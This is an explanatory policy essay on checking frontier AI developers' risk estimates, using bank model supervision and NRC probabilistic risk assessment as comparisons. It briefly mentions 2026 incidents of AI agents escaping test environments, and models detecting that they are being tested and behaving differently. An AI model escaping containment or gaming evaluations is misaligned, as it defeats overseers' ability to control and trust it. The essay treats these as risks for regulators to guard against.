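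However, a regulator can fix the limit and leave the methods open. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes performance-based regulation as specifying a measurable outcome that the applicant may reach by any method. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk limits stay useful over time for this reason, and that they give companies a continuing incentive to find cheaper and more effective safeguards. The speed of change is therefore a good reason to let developers choose their methods, but not the acceptable level of risk.

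A regulator can only require an outcome it can measure, and it can't yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe. It would have to use tests instead, and tests go out of date. It could replace them every year if it had the staff.

### Whether oversight can correct the bias

Several studies found that banks' risk estimates erred in the banks' favour, even though supervisors had approved the models and could compare the estimates with real losses. AI supervisors have much less data to compare with a developer's estimates. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, 166 experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The two highest-rated statements were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). The survey dates from autumn 2024 and drew mainly on a network of policy experts, so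 it does not represent the whole field.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. They add that regulators may need to make their own risk estimates. If so, the developer's estimate would no longer settle compliance, because the regulator would rely on its own.

Oversight can still help without a complete second estimate. A reviewer who discovers that a software tool crashed during a test can correct that error without knowing the total risk. A biased choice among defensible assumptions is much harder to correct. If experts' estimates of the number of attempts run from 10 to 200 a year, a developer can choose 10 and report a twentieth of the risk it would have reported with 200, and no reviewer could prove that the choice was wrong.

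Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They also think it is unwise to rely entirely on governments for the necessary expertise and speed, which is part of why they argue for external audits.

### What banks have that AI developers lack

Bank supervisors could tolerate some bias because they had three protections outside the models. The first was regular data on losses, which AI developers have only for common harms such as phishing.

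Bank supervisors also had a standard calculation to use when a bank's risk model failed. No regulator has published one for AI risk. The nearest equivalent is the amount of computing used in training, which anyone with the figures can calculate. But Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to select models for closer scrutiny.

The biggest difference between a bank and an AI developer is capital. In the earlier example, a bank that reported a default probability of 0.5% when the truth was 1% still held 71% of the capital it needed to absorb losses. If an AI developer estimates eight expected deaths a year and the true figure is 16, no reserve can make up for the other eight. Insurance could compensate the victims' families, but it could not undo the harm, which would fall mostly on people with no stake in the company. Like capital, a safety margin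 under the Code allows for errors in the estimate, but it does not help once the harm has happened.

### Three thousand years without a catastrophe

A developer might point to its record and say that none of its models has ever caused a catastrophe. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs a record so long that a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

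0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995 years.

A useful approximation for small probabilities is 3 ÷ p.

| Years without a catastrophe | What the record rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A yearly probability above 95% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

A single catastrophe during that time would raise the requirement to about 4,740 years.

Ten companies could pool their records and collect ten years of evidence every year, which would cut the wait to 300 years. But the calculation holds only if the years are independent and the risk stays the same. Companies face many of the same attackers, and one new technique might work on all their models. They also replace their models every few months, and a safe record for one model is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

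A short record without a catastrophe should barely change a regulator's estimate of the risk. Suppose a regulator thinks that yearly probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance it assigns to the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 48%.

### Substitutes for backtesting

Developers can check their estimates without waiting for a catastrophe by comparing them with events that happen more often. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses, small-scale harm and the factors that contribute to risk. In a near miss, some protections fail but another one prevents the harm.

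In the invented example, 20 people a year attempt an attack and 10% get past the safeguards, so the developer should expect two bypasses a year. If it finds seven, its estimate is probably too low, because a true average of two would produce seven or more in a year less than 1% of the time. Using seven instead of two raises the estimate from 2 × 0.004 = 0.008 extra attacks a year to 7 × 0.004 = 0.028. Finding two bypasses would be weaker evidence that the estimate was right, since monitoring may have missed others.

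The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments provide similar evidence about loss of control. Outsiders can use them to check a company's claims about its containment without waiting for a catastrophe.

Developers can also predict the intermediate steps of a harm scenario, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task with the model's help. Even if each prediction is accurate, multiplying them together can give the wrong risk estimate. Suppose that two of the 20 attackers are skilled and each have a 3.2% chance of success with the model, while the other 18 each have a 0.2% chance. The average is 0.5%, as the developer assumed. If the two who get past the safeguards are the skilled ones, the expected number of successful attacks is 2 × 0.032 = 0.064 a year, more than six times the 0.01 that the developer would calculate from the average. The developer needs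 to know the chance of success among people who get past the safeguards, which is harder to measure.

Another substitute is to score forecasts once the answer is known. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. That difference would be too small to notice among the scores for other questions, even though one forecaster thinks the risk is ten times as high as the other does.

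Scoring works better for questions such as whether someone will publish a universal jailbreak within a month of release. A good record on those questions is some reason to trust a forecaster about rarer events, but someone who judges a 20% chance well may still judge a 0.1% chance badly.

All these substitutes are better at showing that an estimate is too low than at confirming that a low estimate is correct. A regulator could therefore require a developer to raise its estimate after bad results, but should be slow to accept a lower estimate based on good results alone.

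### How nuclear regulation uses an operator's own calculation

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI than banking is, because its worst accidents are also too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting them. A fleet of 100 identical reactors would have to run for about 300 years without serious core damage to show from the record alone that such damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Operators instead use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways an accident could start, work out which combinations of equipment failure and human error would let it get worse, and add up the frequencies.

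The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how an operator can use this calculation to support a change to its plant's licensing basis, the requirements and commitments under which the plant runs. One such change would be testing certain valves less often. The current version, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), uses two measures. Core damage frequency is the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. Large early release frequency covers accidents that release radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

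| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show a total below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times stricter in each row.

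Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 40 in a million and the new valve schedule would add 3 in a million. The NRC would consider the request because the new total, 43 in a million, is below 100 in a million (1 in 10,000). It would not consider the same request from a plant that started at 200 in a million. Operators should also track the cumulative effect of their changes.

The operator must do more than meet the numbers. The change must also comply with existing regulations (unless the operator is asking for an exemption), keep sufficient safety margins and preserve defence in depth, and the operator must then monitor its effects. Defence in depth means several layers of protection: a robust design, systems that prevent core damage, a containment structure in case those systems fail, and measures such as evacuation in case containment fails too. The NRC's guide says that none of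 the various analyses "is sufficient in and of itself".

A risk assessment can include only the failures that analysts have thought of. The NRC calls this completeness uncertainty and admits that its size is difficult or impossible to determine. For example, no current method can calculate how a plant's management affects its risk. The NRC considered a more generous policy in theory but chose to allow only small increases in risk, partly because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. That reasoning applies more strongly to AI, which is a newer industry.

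The NRC now wants to let operators rely more on their own calculations. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) summarises a rule that the agency proposed in July. Under the provision for changes that need no prior approval, operators could use numerical risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency. They could also propose alternatives to specific acceptance criteria, but would have to show the same level of safety. As of August, the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

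In the same year, US regulators proposed relying less on banks' credit models and more on nuclear operators' risk calculations. These proposals conflict less than they seem to, because a nuclear operator's calculation supports an exception to detailed rules that otherwise still apply, and the NRC can check the calculation against its own risk models, which cover every operating US plant.

An AI developer could use the same method to justify relaxing one safeguard, but it would first need a credible estimate of the total risk. Nuclear operators have an agreed technical standard for estimating risk, whereas Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. The developer in the invented example is already at eight times its limit, so a regulator following the NRC's approach would tell it to look for ways to reduce risk before asking to increase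 it.

Layers of protection are also less dependable against people who are trying to defeat them. If a filter and a monitoring system each miss 1 attack in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. But if 1 attack in 200 uses a trick that defeats both, then both miss at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many. An AI developer should therefore have to show that no single technique can defeat several layers.

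### Three designs for AI

Regulators could let developers choose the risk limit, set the limit themselves and let developers estimate the risk, or require every model to pass a common test regardless of the developer's estimate.

The EU Code mostly takes the first course, through the tiers that developers define. Developer-set limits fail, however, when competition rewards loose ones. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with their own risk limits now, since every release already involves an implicit decision about acceptable risk, but they regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set limits in the end. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos of SaferAI welcomes the Code but objects that companies can still decide what counts as acceptable risk. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave their lowest score,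 −1.43, to the idea that companies alone should set thresholds. They gave −1.03 to a temporary version in which governments would eventually take over.

Papadatos would prefer regulators to set explicit limits in future, as they do in aviation. He calculates that the US aviation limit equals one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. He concedes that such limits are still hard to define for every AI risk. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country, so other industries offer no obvious number to copy. A participant in the public consultation that accompanied the survey objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Experts also mildly rejected having governments alone set thresholds (−0.42)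 and generally preferred to involve several groups.

A regulator's limit does little to constrain a developer if the risk estimate is so uncertain that the developer can defend a figure on either side of the limit, as in the invented example.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest to proposing a common test. Regulators would eventually use independent tests to decide whether a company could release a potentially high-risk model. If the results did not show that the model was acceptably safe, regulators could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. Brundage and colleagues' worry about depending entirely on governments applies here, although accredited private auditors could run the tests. A common test fails if it overlooks a danger, if developers train their models to pass it or if a model detects that it is being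 tested and behaves differently. Belfield would also use training compute to choose which models to examine, and he admits that his proposals would be less compelling if companies learned to build dangerous models with much less compute.

The next table applies each design to the invented example. The developer's own limit is 0.01 extra attacks a year, the regulator's limit is 0.001, and the common test allows at most 1.25% of attackers to get past the safeguards.

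| Situation | Developer's limit | Regulator's limit | Common test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail against 10%, and the developer honestly estimates 0.008 | Release | Stop | Stop |
| The same model, but the developer reports 0.0008 | Release | Release | Stop |
| Safeguards fail against 1%, but 400 people a year attempt the attack, and the developer honestly estimates 0.016 | Stop | Stop | Release |

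The common test doesn't use the developer's estimate, which is why it catches the dishonest estimate and also why it misses the danger in the last row, where the safeguards are good but the number of attackers is unusually high.

Regulators would stop the release in all three cases if they treated the test as a minimum and let the developer's estimate make the decision stricter but never looser. A developer whose model failed the test would gain nothing from a low estimate, much as a bank gains nothing from one once the output floor applies. But the developer in the last row could still release its model if it assumed only 20 attempts a year and so reported 0.0008.
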